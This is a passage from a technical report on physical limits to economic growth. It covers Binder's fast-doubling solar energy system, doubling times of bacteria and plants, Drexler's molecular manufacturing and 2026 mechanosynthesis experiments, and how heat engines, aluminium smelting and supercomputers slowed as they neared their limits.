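| Total | 10.4 | – | 154 |

The fastest possible growth uses all of the system's energy to build more of the system, so g(T + gS) = 1, or

gT + g²S = 1

With T = 10.4 and S = 154, the solution is

g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) = 0.054 per day

The growth rate of 0.054 per day is about 20 per year, and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.054, or 13 days. At this rate, 44% of the energy goes into factories. Without the factory term, the doubling time would be 7 days.

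### Construction and transport delays

As with construction delays in today's economy, energy put in ℓ days before the system starts working counts e^(gℓ) times as much. The table adds Binder's estimates of these delays and assumes that transport takes no time. All doubling times are in days.

| Design | Without factories or delays | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storage, factories beside the panels | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
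| Storage, factories beside the panels | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| No storage, 1,000 km line | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
| Storage, 1,000 km line | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

At 1,000 km, storage shortens the doubling time more than you would expect from the payback times alone, because without storage the factories stand idle at night and the economy needs more of them for the same output.

The delays in making and installing the system itself are short. About two-thirds of the energy is used only a day or two before the system starts working, and much of that delay is the wait for sunrise. Refining copper and nickel takes a week but uses little of the energy. Factories take longer to build. Binder allows two to three weeks for most and up to five for aluminium smelters and porcelain kilns, whose linings crack if heated too quickly.

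Transport could easily take longer than manufacturing. Most materials make two or three trips on the way from the mine to the finished system, so ten days per trip would add about 25 days. Without counting factories, this delay would lengthen the doubling time of the 1,000 km design with storage from 9 to 19 days. When Binder includes factories, the doubling time for all four designs stays between about ten days and a month, even with 12 days per trip. He expects AI to reduce most of these delays to less than a day if the factories are close together.

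Building a factory in two to three weeks is a much bolder assumption. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build. If every plant took that long, the same calculation would give a doubling time of about a month instead of 16 days. Construction time therefore matters about as much as transport, but neither would slow energy production to annual doubling.

### Most of the gain comes from using less material

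A large silicon solar farm now takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Binder's closest equivalent, with no storage and no long power line, takes 1.7 days with materials made by current processes. That is a 210-fold gain, or 2.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and nearly all of it comes from making the system lighter. Reducing the energy use of every process to the Gibbs floor would shorten the time to 0.4 days, a further gain of only 0.6 OOMs.

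Including factories in the calculation makes the thermodynamic gain even smaller. For the 1,000 km design with storage, reducing T from 10.4 to 3.4 days with S unchanged shortens the doubling time from 13 days to 10. If the energy needed to build the factories also fell by the same proportion, the doubling time would be 6 days.

Trying to reach the floor could even slow growth. Saving energy in a smelter usually takes extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, and that equipment takes energy to build. If an improvement halved T but doubled S, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to 14. An economy might therefore grow faster with wasteful factories that take little energy to build, just as it might with flimsy panels.

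This makes the Gibbs floor a poor guide to how much faster growth could get. The embodied energy of these materials is only three or four times the floor, so a forecaster who looked only at this ratio would miss most of the possible improvement. The larger gain depends on how thin a panel can be and how short a life its owners will accept, neither of which can be looked up in thermodynamic tables.

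### How well the design holds up

Nobody has built the system, and some of its parts have not worked for as long as it requires. The best laboratory cells with two perovskite layers convert 28% of sunlight into electricity, and Binder expects complete panels to reach 22–25%. He assumes 25%, but at 22% the reference design's payback time would rise only from 10.4 days to 10.7.

Because the factories grow so fast, the film's durability matters less than it might seem. The film has to protect its perovskite from moisture for a year, but if it lasted only a month and robots replaced it each time, the doubling time would rise by less than half a day. Growth would slow more if the perovskite turned out to need glass. A sheet two millimetres thick weighs 5 kilograms per square metre, and at roughly 10 MJ per kilogram it would take 12 times as much energy to make as the whole film. This would raise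 the payback time to about 32 days and the doubling time to at least 25 days.

Binder considers the batteries' catalyst his biggest open assumption about storage. The catalyst, a mixture of iron, nitrogen and carbon that helps oxygen react, has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than a year (8,760 hours). Simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%. The system would then need more panels, but its payback time would increase by only a few hours.

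The factory estimates are harder to check. Binder developed the solar design with the AI model Claude and used Claude to list the materials for the lightest plant that could carry out each process. He gives the full list for an aluminium smelting cell, which contains 45 tonnes of carbon electrodes, 27 tonnes of steel and 86 tonnes of concrete, and takes 2.6 terajoules to make. The cell produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which is realistic for a large modern cell. But the list leaves out the building around the cell and the crane for changing its electrodes, so it probably understates the energy needed to build a smelter.

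Binder compares the ten most important processes with the closest industries in the American data. Most of his plants break even up to six times faster than today's industries, and two break even more slowly. Transport differs the most, with a breakeven time of 38 days instead of 732, because his vehicles work around the clock. Using today's breakeven times for all ten processes would raise S from 154 to about 410 and the doubling time from 13 days to 18.

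Binder also runs a harsher test, putting the system's materials into the input-output tables and including all the capital that today's factories and their suppliers use. This raises the doubling time to 32 days, before any delays. He attributes part of the increase to suppliers that his simpler production chain doesn't need. But some of those suppliers may provide things that the AI-written lists left out, and the data can't show which explanation is right. Either way, energy production could still double in far less than a year. Even if today's heavier factories also took 168 days to build, the doubling time would be roughly two months.

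### Why this is an upper bound and not a forecast

Binder's equation includes the energy needed to build factories, but not the machines or labour. He assumes that robots are abundant and that there are enough chips to run them. The energy for robots matters little, since needing ten times as many installation machines would raise the doubling time only from 13 days to about 14. The harder problem is making motors, sensors and chips, which have long supply chains and need precise manufacturing. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He accepts that making complex machinery might, and finds the limits on it much harder to estimate from physics.

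*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six weeks if its work were valued at a human wage of $30 an hour. That payback time doesn't measure how quickly robots could make more robots, and wages would be a poor guide to the value of their work once robots were plentiful. Commenting as djbinder, Binder also says he assumes someone has already done the research needed to create AI and robotic workers.

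The table of industries shows how much these omissions could matter. With today's methods, machine tools alone would keep the economy from doubling in less than 20 days, compared with 13 days for the energy system. A limit based on one industry can also be far too short for the whole economy. The limit is 28 days for oil and gas but 7 months for the whole economy. To double in two weeks, the economy would need similar improvements in every industry it depends on.

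*The industrial explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Binder's calculation shows that energy need not prevent this, but it gives little evidence that robots could multiply so quickly.

The 13-day figure also assumes that the system's entire output goes into building more of it. If half went to other uses, the doubling time would be 21 days, and if nine-tenths did, it would be 81 days. A working economy would need much of its energy for other things, including the robots and chips that the equation leaves out.

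The bound applies to this design and the factories Binder describes, so a lighter design could beat it. Some algae double in a few hours, though they can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances. Binder can't rule out that energy systems might double in several days if very small machines could do all their work beside the panels, without power lines. But he expects nanotechnology that still needs storage and long power lines to take weeks to double.

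The most useful result for modellers is that advanced solar technology could power growth at the slower pace of one doubling a year. With today's solar farms, an economy growing that fast would need more than its entire electricity output just to build new farms, so it couldn't sustain the pace. With Binder's reference design, it would need only about 4%, including replacing the whole system every year. Even if the true payback time were five times his estimate, energy would not prevent annual doubling. A model that switches to advanced solar technology can therefore relax its energy constraint, but it still needs separate limits on machinery, robots and chips.

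## Biology and molecular manufacturing

Bacteria, plants and animals collect energy, make materials and build copies of themselves, which no factory can yet do without people. Forecasters treat biology both as a technology with its own limits and as evidence of how fast machines could multiply. It is also the main precedent for molecular manufacturing, the proposal to build objects by using tiny machines to position individual molecules.

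The table compares three biological processes with their limits. These limits apply to the way life works now, and a different design could exceed them.

| Process | Limit | Present value | Ratio | Headroom (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis in crops such as wheat (C3) | 4.6% | about 2% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Photosynthesis in crops such as maize (C4) | 6.0% | about 3% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Enzyme efficiency, per second per mole per litre | 10⁸–10⁹ | 10⁵ | 1,000–10,000 | 3–4 |
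| Doubling time of *E. coli* bacteria | 6 minutes | 20 minutes | 3.3 | 0.5 |

### Photosynthesis

*Improving Photosynthetic Efficiency for Greater Yield* (Zhu, Long and Ort, 2010) traces the energy in sunlight through each step to biomass in two groups of plants. C3 plants include wheat, rice and soybeans. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves. The table shows the percentage of the original energy that remains after each step in the best case.

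| After this step | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding light outside 400–700 nanometres | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Reflection and transmission | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Loss of the extra energy in bluer light | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Thermodynamic limit on useful work | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Making sugar | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Photorespiration | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

A blue photon carries up to 75% more energy than a red one, but chlorophyll loses the excess as heat. Thermodynamics then allows at most 63% of a red photon's energy to do work. A C3 plant needs at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar. A C4 plant needs twelve, because it uses energy to concentrate the carbon dioxide. Doing so avoids photorespiration, which begins when the enzyme rubisco reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide and wastes about half of a C3 plant's gains. Both kinds of plant then burn at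 least 30% of their sugar to grow and maintain themselves.

Under favourable conditions, crops convert about 2% (C3) or 3% (C4) of sunlight into biomass, according to *Improving crop yield potential*. Zhu and colleagues cite two of the best plants, both C4 grasses, which converted 7.8% of the usable light, or 3.8% of all sunlight, over a long period. That leaves only 0.2 OOMs of headroom.

Most crops fall short of their physical limits because their top leaves get more light than they can use. In dim light, a leaf uses more than 80% of the photons it absorbs, but in full sunlight it uses less than 10%. Breeders could reduce this waste by making the upper leaves steeper or paler, so that more light reaches the leaves below. Zhu and colleagues think that combining this with better enzymes could more than double the yield potential of major crops.

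The limits depend on the carbon dioxide concentration as well as the plant. An earlier version of the analysis, *What is the maximum efficiency with which photosynthesis can convert solar energy* (2008), found that C4 plants would lose their advantage as carbon dioxide approached 700 parts per million. The limits also depend on whether the input is all sunlight or only the light plants can use. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*, a 2026 review, cites a maximum of 12% for plants, twice the C4 limit in the table. Zhu and colleagues get 12.3% for C4 plants when they count only the usable light, so the two reviews may differ only in which light they count.

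Commercial solar panels already convert 25% of sunlight into electricity, far above any of these limits. Electricity has to be used at once, whereas plants store energy as fuel, so Blankenship, Tiede and colleagues compare photosynthesis with panels that split water to make hydrogen. If the splitting were 70% efficient, a 25% efficient panel would store 17.5% of the sunlight's energy, still about three times the C4 limit. Better photosynthesis could greatly help farmers, but there is little reason to use plants to meet an economy's growing energy needs.

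### Enzymes

An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction by binding a molecule, its substrate, and converting it. The enzyme's turnover rate, k_cat, is the number of reactions one enzyme molecule completes per second when substrate is plentiful. When substrate is scarce, the rate is k_cat/K_M times the substrate concentration, where K_M is the concentration at which the enzyme works at half its maximum speed. Biochemists use k_cat/K_M to measure an enzyme's efficiency.

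This efficiency has a limit because an enzyme can't convert molecules faster than they reach it. For molecules that diffuse at a rate D towards a target of radius R, the number of collisions per second is 4πDR times the concentration. With typical values for a small molecule in water (D = 10⁻⁹ square metres per second and R = 1 nanometre), 4πDR is about 8 × 10⁹ litres per mole per second. Only a small part of an enzyme's surface is active, which lowers the practical limit to between 10⁸ and 10⁹.

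Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues, in *The moderately efficient enzyme*, collected published measurements for several thousand enzymes. The typical enzyme had an efficiency of about 10⁵, which is 3 to 4 OOMs below the ceiling, and completed about ten reactions a second. A few are far more efficient, and a CSB/SJU table of fast enzymes lists crotonase at 2.8 × 10⁸ and triose phosphate isomerase at 2.4 × 10⁸.

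Both of these fast enzymes exceed the 10⁸ that *Conserved interfaces mediate multiple protein–protein interactions in a prokaryotic metabolon* uses as the diffusion limit, although diffusion is slower in a crowded cell than in a test tube. BioNumbers' *Boundary to enzyme turnover rate suggested by theoretical limitations* gives a maximum turnover of 10⁶ to 10⁷ reactions a second, but the CSB/SJU table lists catalase at 4 × 10⁷. The two figures are compatible if the table counts the whole molecule, because catalase has four active sites and each would then catalyze 10⁷ reactions a second.

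Evolution probably left most enzymes slow because speeding them up would not have helped the organism. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* explains that once an enzyme no longer limits the rate of its pathway, making it faster brings almost no benefit. This makes the 3 to 4 OOMs promising for chemical engineers, who can choose which reaction matters. But it would be a mistake for a growth model to use them as the amount by which living things could speed up. Making every enzyme in a cell a thousand times faster would not make the cell grow a thousand times faster, because other parts of the cell would then limit its growth.

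### Why bacteria can't double faster

The most important of those other parts is the ribosome, which makes all of a cell's proteins, including the proteins in ribosomes. A cell can't double faster than its ribosomes do. *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate* (Széliová, Müller and Zanghellini, 2024) gives the standard calculation. The proteins in an *E. coli* ribosome contain about 7,400 amino acids, and a ribosome links 21 of them a second, so it needs 7,400 / 21 = 352 seconds, or about 6 minutes, to make the protein for another ribosome.

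This is the same kind of limit as a solar panel's energy payback time. Six minutes slightly overstates the strict minimum, because it assumes each ribosome makes its copy alone. If many ribosomes divide the work, each new one can start helping sooner, and the doubling time falls towards 6 × ln 2, or about 4 minutes.

A real cell also has to copy everything that supplies its ribosomes. *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* (Abner, Šverns et al., 2023) models a series of simplified cells, each with more parts than the last.

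| What the cell has to copy | Shortest doubling time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Ribosomal proteins only | 6 |
| Also the enzymes that make amino acids | 16 |
| Also RNA and the enzymes that make it | 19 |
| Also the membrane, its proteins and energy supply | 41 |
| Also DNA | 41 |
| Nearly the same cell, fed with ready-made building blocks | 16 |

*E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in a rich broth, so it is within 0.1 OOMs of the model's limit for a well-fed cell. The number of different parts affects doubling time more than the total amount of material does, because each new kind of part needs its own production line, which the ribosomes must also build. Binder's solar system follows the same pattern, since including the factories that make its parts nearly doubled its shortest doubling time.

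The DNA row also shows how an accurate measurement can suggest a false limit. *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes even though copying its genome takes about 40, because the cell starts the next round of copying before the last one has finished, so each daughter cell inherits partly copied chromosomes (*Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States*). Similarly, a factory that takes six months to build does not prevent output from doubling every three months, because construction projects can overlap.

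### Goals with no known limit

Some of the most important goals in biology have no known physical limit. Lifespan is the clearest example. Thermodynamics does not require bodies to wear out, because a living thing takes in energy and can use it to replace damaged parts. The longest confirmed human life is 122 years, but bowhead whales can live for more than 200. Lines of reproductive cells have continued for billions of years, though partly by discarding damaged cells, which is harder to do with a person's brain.

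The same applies to curing disease or improving memory. An analyst can calculate how much energy the body needs for repair, but that gives no maximum age. A table of headroom should therefore list lifespan as "unknown", and cite the bowhead whale as evidence that a mammal can exceed the human record by at least 0.2 OOMs. The speed of progress is easier to put bounds on. Testing whether a treatment lets people live to 150 would take decades, however many AI systems worked on it, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the result.

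### Doubling times as evidence for models of growth

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast robots and factories could multiply once technology approaches its limits. They note that some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They give most weight to the animals because a self-copying machine is useful to people only if its descendants can eventually build everything in a modern economy, and bacteria may be too simple for that. Flies have brains and respond to what they sense, but they are weak, so rats are the safer comparison.

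However, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the machines could take instructions from AI systems elsewhere. If so, they wouldn't need brains of their own, and the case for preferring flies to bacteria is weaker. Strength and the ability to handle large objects would matter more.

They check the biological comparison with a calculation based on learning curves, which describe how costs fall as production grows. They start with a doubling time of one year and fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that used 100 watts each, there could be 10¹⁴ of them, an increase of 9 OOMs. They estimate that the number of robots has to grow by 1 to 5 OOMs to shorten the doubling time by one OOM. The final doubling time is then a few days at the slow end, a few hours in the middle and less than a second at the fast end. They conclude that this supports a doubling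 time of days or weeks, but only the slow end does. A learning curve sets no minimum doubling time, so their limit comes from the biological comparison.

Denain and Ho, in their essay for Epoch AI, accept that fruit flies prove physical things can double very fast, but object that such comparisons are prone to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the example that suits it. The wide range of doubling times supports their objection. Rats take about 3,000 times as long to double as *E. coli*. Humans, the only animals that have built an industrial economy, take around 20 years in the fastest-growing countries. Robots could skip the growing up and learning that take much of that time, but each such adjustment still has to be justified.

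Flies and rats also have the advantage of eating food that other organisms have made, and a count of rats leaves out the fields that feed them. In Abner and colleagues' model, a cell that has to make its own building blocks takes more than twice as long to double as one that receives them. Plants are a fairer comparison because they start from sunlight, air, water and minerals. In the online discussion of *The industrial explosion*, a commenter cited duckweed, a small floating plant, as evidence that solar panels might generate the energy used to make them in a day or two. Duckweed typically doubles in 1.3 to 4.5 days.

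A rough calculation shows why duckweed grows so fast. Suppose its leaves contain 30 grams of dry matter per square metre, at 17 megajoules per kilogram, or about 0.5 megajoules in total. At a sunny site that receives 200 watts per square metre, a plant with 2% efficiency gains 4 watts and needs 35 hours to store that much energy. Binder's plastic solar film takes 28 hours to generate the energy needed to make it. It delivers ten times as much power as the duckweed but takes eight times as much energy to make. Duckweed grows fast despite its inefficient photosynthesis because it has almost no structure to build, and Binder made his panel fast by giving it very little structure too.

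Binder concludes that nothing like algae could power an economy, because algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances. People could burn algae to make electricity, but if the algae store 2% of the sunlight's energy, a 40% efficient power station would turn only 0.8% of the sunlight's energy into electricity. Trees form large structures but take years to grow. No known organism combines the speed of algae with the abilities of an industrial economy, so biology shows that simple things can double in hours or days but leaves open whether complex ones can.

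### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing. Machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points, so that each bond forms where the design requires it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill treat this as the last phase of an industrial explosion, after AI-directed human labour and self-copying robots.

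In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be 69 billion of them. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) gives more careful estimates:

- Each device could carry out more than a million operations a second.
- A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.
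- A production system could double its own capital in the same time.

The speed comes from the machines' small size. If moving parts travel at a fixed speed, a machine a thousand times smaller finishes each movement in a thousandth of the time, so it also processes its own weight of material that much faster.

The estimates are consistent. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that places a million atoms a second places 10¹⁰ in 10,000 seconds, so the factory needs 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. If each device contained 100 million atoms, together they would weigh 10 grams, which leaves plenty of room for frames, conveyors and controls.

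The three-hour doubling time leaves out the power supply. If making a kilogram took 10 megajoules, a one-kilogram factory would need a kilowatt to double in three hours. With panels like Binder's, that means 25 square metres of film weighing 2.5 kilograms, and the film alone takes more than a day to generate the energy needed to make it. Even with perfect molecular machines, a solar-powered economy would therefore take at least several days to double under Binder's energy limits.

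### The objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never work. He reasoned that a machine would have to hold every atom near the reacting site to control a reaction, and that a space about a nanometre wide has no room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom being moved would often stick to them. He added that a single device placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material, so the plan depended on the machines copying themselves.

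Drexler replied that his design has no such fingers. A tool holds one reactive molecule, and the structure around it guides the reaction, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Life does show that molecular machines can follow instructions, but the ribosome performs about 20 operations a second, nearly 5 OOMs fewer than Drexler's devices would. Catalase is faster than Drexler requires, but it only breaks up a very small molecule and doesn't position anything.

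Later critics, including the physicist Richard Jones, objected that heat makes small parts shake and that bare surfaces rearrange themselves or stick together. The size of the shaking is easy to estimate. A part held with stiffness k_s moves by a typical distance of

σ = √(kT / k_s)

At room temperature, thermal motion moves a part with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre by 0.013 nanometres, less than a tenth of the length of a carbon bond. A soft, protein-like part with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre would move 0.2 nanometres, more than a bond length. Thermal motion is therefore a serious objection to soft machines, but much less so to the stiff, diamond-like ones that Drexler proposed. It is harder to say whether anyone can build those, and whether their surfaces would stay as designed.

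At the request of Congress, the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It concluded that researchers could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but could not reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds or energy efficiency they would achieve. It neither endorsed the proposal nor declared it impossible, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

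Some people who are trying to build such machines think the main problem is predicting how structures will behave. Without corrections, the usual simulation methods leave out the weak attraction between nearby molecules, and surfaces in the laboratory have rearranged in ways that simulations using less compute missed. On this view, even a very capable AI would need years of experiments, because it would have few existing measurements to learn from. Others expect such an AI to find more patterns in existing data, or to use only structures whose behaviour is easy to predict. For a takeoff model, this disagreement affects when molecular manufacturing arrives more than the limit it could reach.

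### Where experiments stood in 2026

Two papers from 2026 report tests of the basic step using an unusual form of scanning tunnelling microscope, a device that normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface to detect single atoms. In these tests, the microscope moved a flat silicon chip over upright molecules fixed to a surface, and the molecules served as the tips. Each of these "molecular tools" is a small cage of atoms on three legs that carries a pair of carbon atoms, initially protected by an iodine atom.

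*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes how researchers used the tools to build carbon structures at 4 K (−269 °C). They first removed hydrogen from a chosen spot on the chip to leave a reactive site. They then repeatedly lowered the chip towards a tool and raised it again, going slightly deeper each time, until the tool's carbon pair bonded to the site and stayed there. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that the same kind of tool can either add its carbon pair to the chip or remove a silicon atom from it.

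These results are strong evidence against Smalley's objections in their general form. One tool was enough to control the reaction, and the carbon didn't stick to it permanently. But the results cover only a few reactions, at a temperature where thermal motion is almost nine times smaller than at room temperature. The operations are also extremely slow compared with Drexler's design. If one operation takes a minute, each device is 7.8 OOMs slower than the target of a million operations a second. The factory would also need 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once.

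Automation is beginning to help. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials (AZoNano, *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom*, 2026). Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026) also points to AI-designed proteins and folded DNA, but describes the molecular factory as a long-term goal.

Forecasts that use similar words can describe much more modest technology. Gao (2026) reports in *Experts Discuss Atomic-Level Manufacturing* that the Chinese physicist Song Fengqi expects "atomic-level manufacturing" to reach industry within ten years. Song's examples are better chip processing and films one atom thick, and none involves machines that copy themselves.

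A modeller can reasonably include molecular manufacturing as a separate scenario, with a doubling time of days and a wide range of arrival dates. It should not set the speed of growth in a central forecast, because nobody has yet built a Drexler-style machine that can make even one of its own parts.

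## How progress has slowed near past limits

Forecasters also have to judge how much of a technology's headroom people will use, and how quickly. Older technologies give some evidence. The table follows three of them towards limits from earlier sections. For heat engines, the limit is the Carnot limit for a modern gas turbine, 85%. For aluminium smelting, it is 22 megajoules (6.1 kilowatt-hours) of electricity per kilogram. For supercomputers, it is the central CMOS estimate by Ho and colleagues, which becomes 1.8 × 10¹³ operations per joule at 64 bits if energy grows with the square of the precision. The gap is the remaining headroom in OOMs.

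| Technology and period | Performance | Gap (OOMs) | OOMs gained per decade | Share of remaining gap closed per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best heat engines, 1712–1776 | 0.5% to 2.5% | 2.23 to 1.53 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Best heat engines, 1776–1910 | 2.5% to 25% | 1.53 to 0.53 | 0.07 | 8% |
| Best heat engines, 1910–2026 | 25% to 64% | 0.53 to 0.12 | 0.04 | 12% |
| Aluminium smelting, 1895–1980 | 40 to 17 kWh/kg | 0.82 to 0.44 | 0.04 | 7% |
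| Aluminium smelting, 1980–2020 | 17 to 14 kWh/kg | 0.44 to 0.36 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Supercomputers, 1997–2022 | 0.0013 to 52 billion operations per joule | 7.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 | 34% |
| Supercomputers, 2022–2026 | 52 to 73 billion operations per joule | 2.5 to 2.4 | 0.4 | 14% |

All three technologies gained fewer orders of magnitude per decade as they approached their limits. The best heat engines now reach three quarters of their limit, and the average smelter reaches a little over two fifths of its limit. Supercomputers are still about a factor of 250 below theirs.

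### Heat engines

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned 0.5% of its fuel's energy into work, according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. It condensed steam inside the cylinder, so each stroke had to reheat the metal. James Watt moved the condensation to a separate vessel, which raised efficiency to 2–3%. Later improvements together raised it another tenfold by the early 20th century. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) calls these later gains less dramatic, which is true of each one individually.

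Part of that tenfold gain came from raising the limit itself. A high-pressure engine of the 1820s took in steam at about 160 °C and condensed it at about 40 °C, which gives a Carnot limit of 28%. A 20th-century power station with steam at 550 °C and cooling at 15 °C has a limit of 65%.

The efficiency of steam power then levelled off well below that limit. Visualizing Energy's *Power plant efficiency since 1900* dates the plateau for coal, oil and nuclear plants to the 1970s, and American coal plants still average only about 33% efficiency. Hotter steam requires expensive alloys and improves efficiency little. The Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, which opened around 1960, was designed for steam at 649 °C, but its operators soon ran it about 40 °C cooler to protect the metal. Even steam at 649 °C would have raised the Carnot limit only from 65% to 69%.

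The next large gain came from gas turbines, which burn fuel directly in the air that drives them and so can work with much hotter gas than a boiler can supply. The first one to generate electricity for a public utility, at Neuchâtel in Switzerland in 1939, was only about 17% efficient, worse than the good steam plants of its day. Decades later, engineers used the turbine's hot exhaust to raise steam for a second turbine, and these combined-cycle plants now reach 64%. Forecasts that extrapolated from coal plants in 1975 or judged gas turbines by their initial efficiency would have missed this gain.

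The average efficiency of American fossil-fuel plants rose from about 4% in 1900 to 39% in 2023, a gain of 1.0 OOM, while the best engines gained about 0.4 OOM. Much of the difference came from owners adopting better machines that already existed.

Asimov Press' *Limit Thinking* argues that working out a theoretical limit often speeds up progress, because it shows engineers how much improvement is possible. Rudolf Diesel, for example, began with Carnot's theory, and his engine reached 26% efficiency in 1897. But engine efficiency grew faster, in orders of magnitude per year, in the century before Carnot published than it has since, so knowing the limit can't have been the main influence on the pace of progress.

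### Aluminium smelting

Aluminium smelters have used the same basic process since 1886, so aluminium shows what happens when no new process replaces the old one. The figures in the table are rounded. The 1895 figure is the least certain, but the slowdown would remain if it were 50 instead of 40.

Freeing a kilogram of aluminium takes 2,980 ampere-hours of charge, however well the cell works, so the energy used depends on the voltage. A cell at 4.2 volts needs at least 12.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Much of that voltage pushes current through the molten salt between the electrodes. Operators could reduce it by bringing the electrodes closer together, but magnetic fields stir the liquid metal, which short-circuits the cell if it touches the upper electrode. They could run less current through each cell to lower the resistive loss, but they would need more cells for the same output.

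Progress has therefore slowed gradually, and cost is a major reason. A company with cheap hydroelectric power has little reason to buy more cells to save electricity. Binder's solar system involves the same trade-off.

The most discussed replacement for the carbon electrodes used in aluminum smelting is an electrode that doesn't burn. It would eliminate the carbon dioxide that carbon electrodes release, but it would also raise the minimum electricity required from 22 to at least 29 megajoules per kilogram, because burning carbon supplies some of the energy. A new design can therefore replace an old one for reasons, such as lower emissions, that are unrelated to the measure a forecaster is tracking.

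### What forecasters got wrong about chips

The best long-run data at fixed precision come from supercomputers, because the TOP500 project ranks them all on the same 64-bit test. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) compares two machines that led the ranking, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Frontier performed 41,570 times as many operations per joule as ASCI Red. About half of the 4.6 OOMs came from transistors that use less energy to switch, and half from better design of the rest of the machine.

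Progress slowed abruptly in 2013. Until then, the average system on the list became about 460 times faster per decade; afterwards, it became only about 28 times faster per decade. Frank and Edwards suggest that the slowdown was a delayed effect of clock speeds levelling off around 2005. Designers had other ways to gain speed for a few years, and then ran out.

Energy efficiency at 64 bits has since almost stopped improving. The record was 72.7 billion operations per joule in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024) and 73.3 billion in June 2026, held by a French system called KAIROS (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that AI data centres are absorbing the new hardware. The November 2026 list has only 27 new systems, which TOP500 says is the fewest ever by a wide margin. Chip designers also now put most of their effort into number formats shorter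 than 64 bits. For these reasons, the slowdown should not be read as a physical limit.

Past forecasts of chip limits went wrong in several ways. Ho and colleagues cite a prediction from Frank (2005), *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, that the technology of 2005 would reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. They found it hard to judge against later chips because it came without an error range. Frank reasoned that a logic signal needs about 1 electronvolt per electron to be reliable, and that signals in 2005 used about 10,000 electrons, so each took roughly 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If a 64-bit operation takes 100,000 signals, one joule is enough for 10 billion operations.

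Frank did not mean this as a limit on later chips. He thought ordinary transistors could work with about 100 electrons, which would allow 1,000 billion operations per joule, and that the industry would get there by 2015 at its historical pace. He thought single-electron devices might add another factor of 100 by 2025. Eleven years after 2015, KAIROS is seven times better than the first figure and 14 times worse than the second.

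Two errors in this forecast partly cancel. Frank expected the energy of a logic signal to fall to a hundredth of its 2005 value, but Frank and Edwards report that the industry's roadmap projects it will stop falling around 2030 at 0.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, a fifth of the 2005 value. Frank also assumed that circuits would need more signals per operation than they do. At 100,000 signals per operation, the roadmap's signal energy would allow only 50 billion operations per joule, which KAIROS already exceeds.

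Leakage from idle transistors was the other major worry. Ho and colleagues recount that leakage was about 0.01% of switching power when the smallest features were 1,000 nanometres wide, and about 10% at 100 nanometres. If that trend had continued, leakage would have matched switching power at about 46 nanometres, which the industry reached around 2007. The roadmap of the early 2000s accordingly predicted that leakage would dominate by the end of the decade. But a 2014 measurement found that leakage used less than 2% of a processor's energy.

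Fin-shaped transistors were a large part of the reason. Frank (2004) had already listed them as a possible remedy in *The Future of Computing*, but still expected leakage to halt progress at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch within four to eight years. Frank and Edwards put the energy per switch in 2022 at about the same level. The predicted limit may prove roughly right, but the industry took about a decade longer than predicted to reach it.

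The forecasters were also partly right about leakage. Chips avoid it in part by running at a higher voltage, which increases switching energy instead. In 2001 the industry expected supply voltages to fall to 0.4–0.5 volts, but they are still around 0.7. Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, so a chip uses about 2.4 times as much at 0.7 volts as it would at 0.45.

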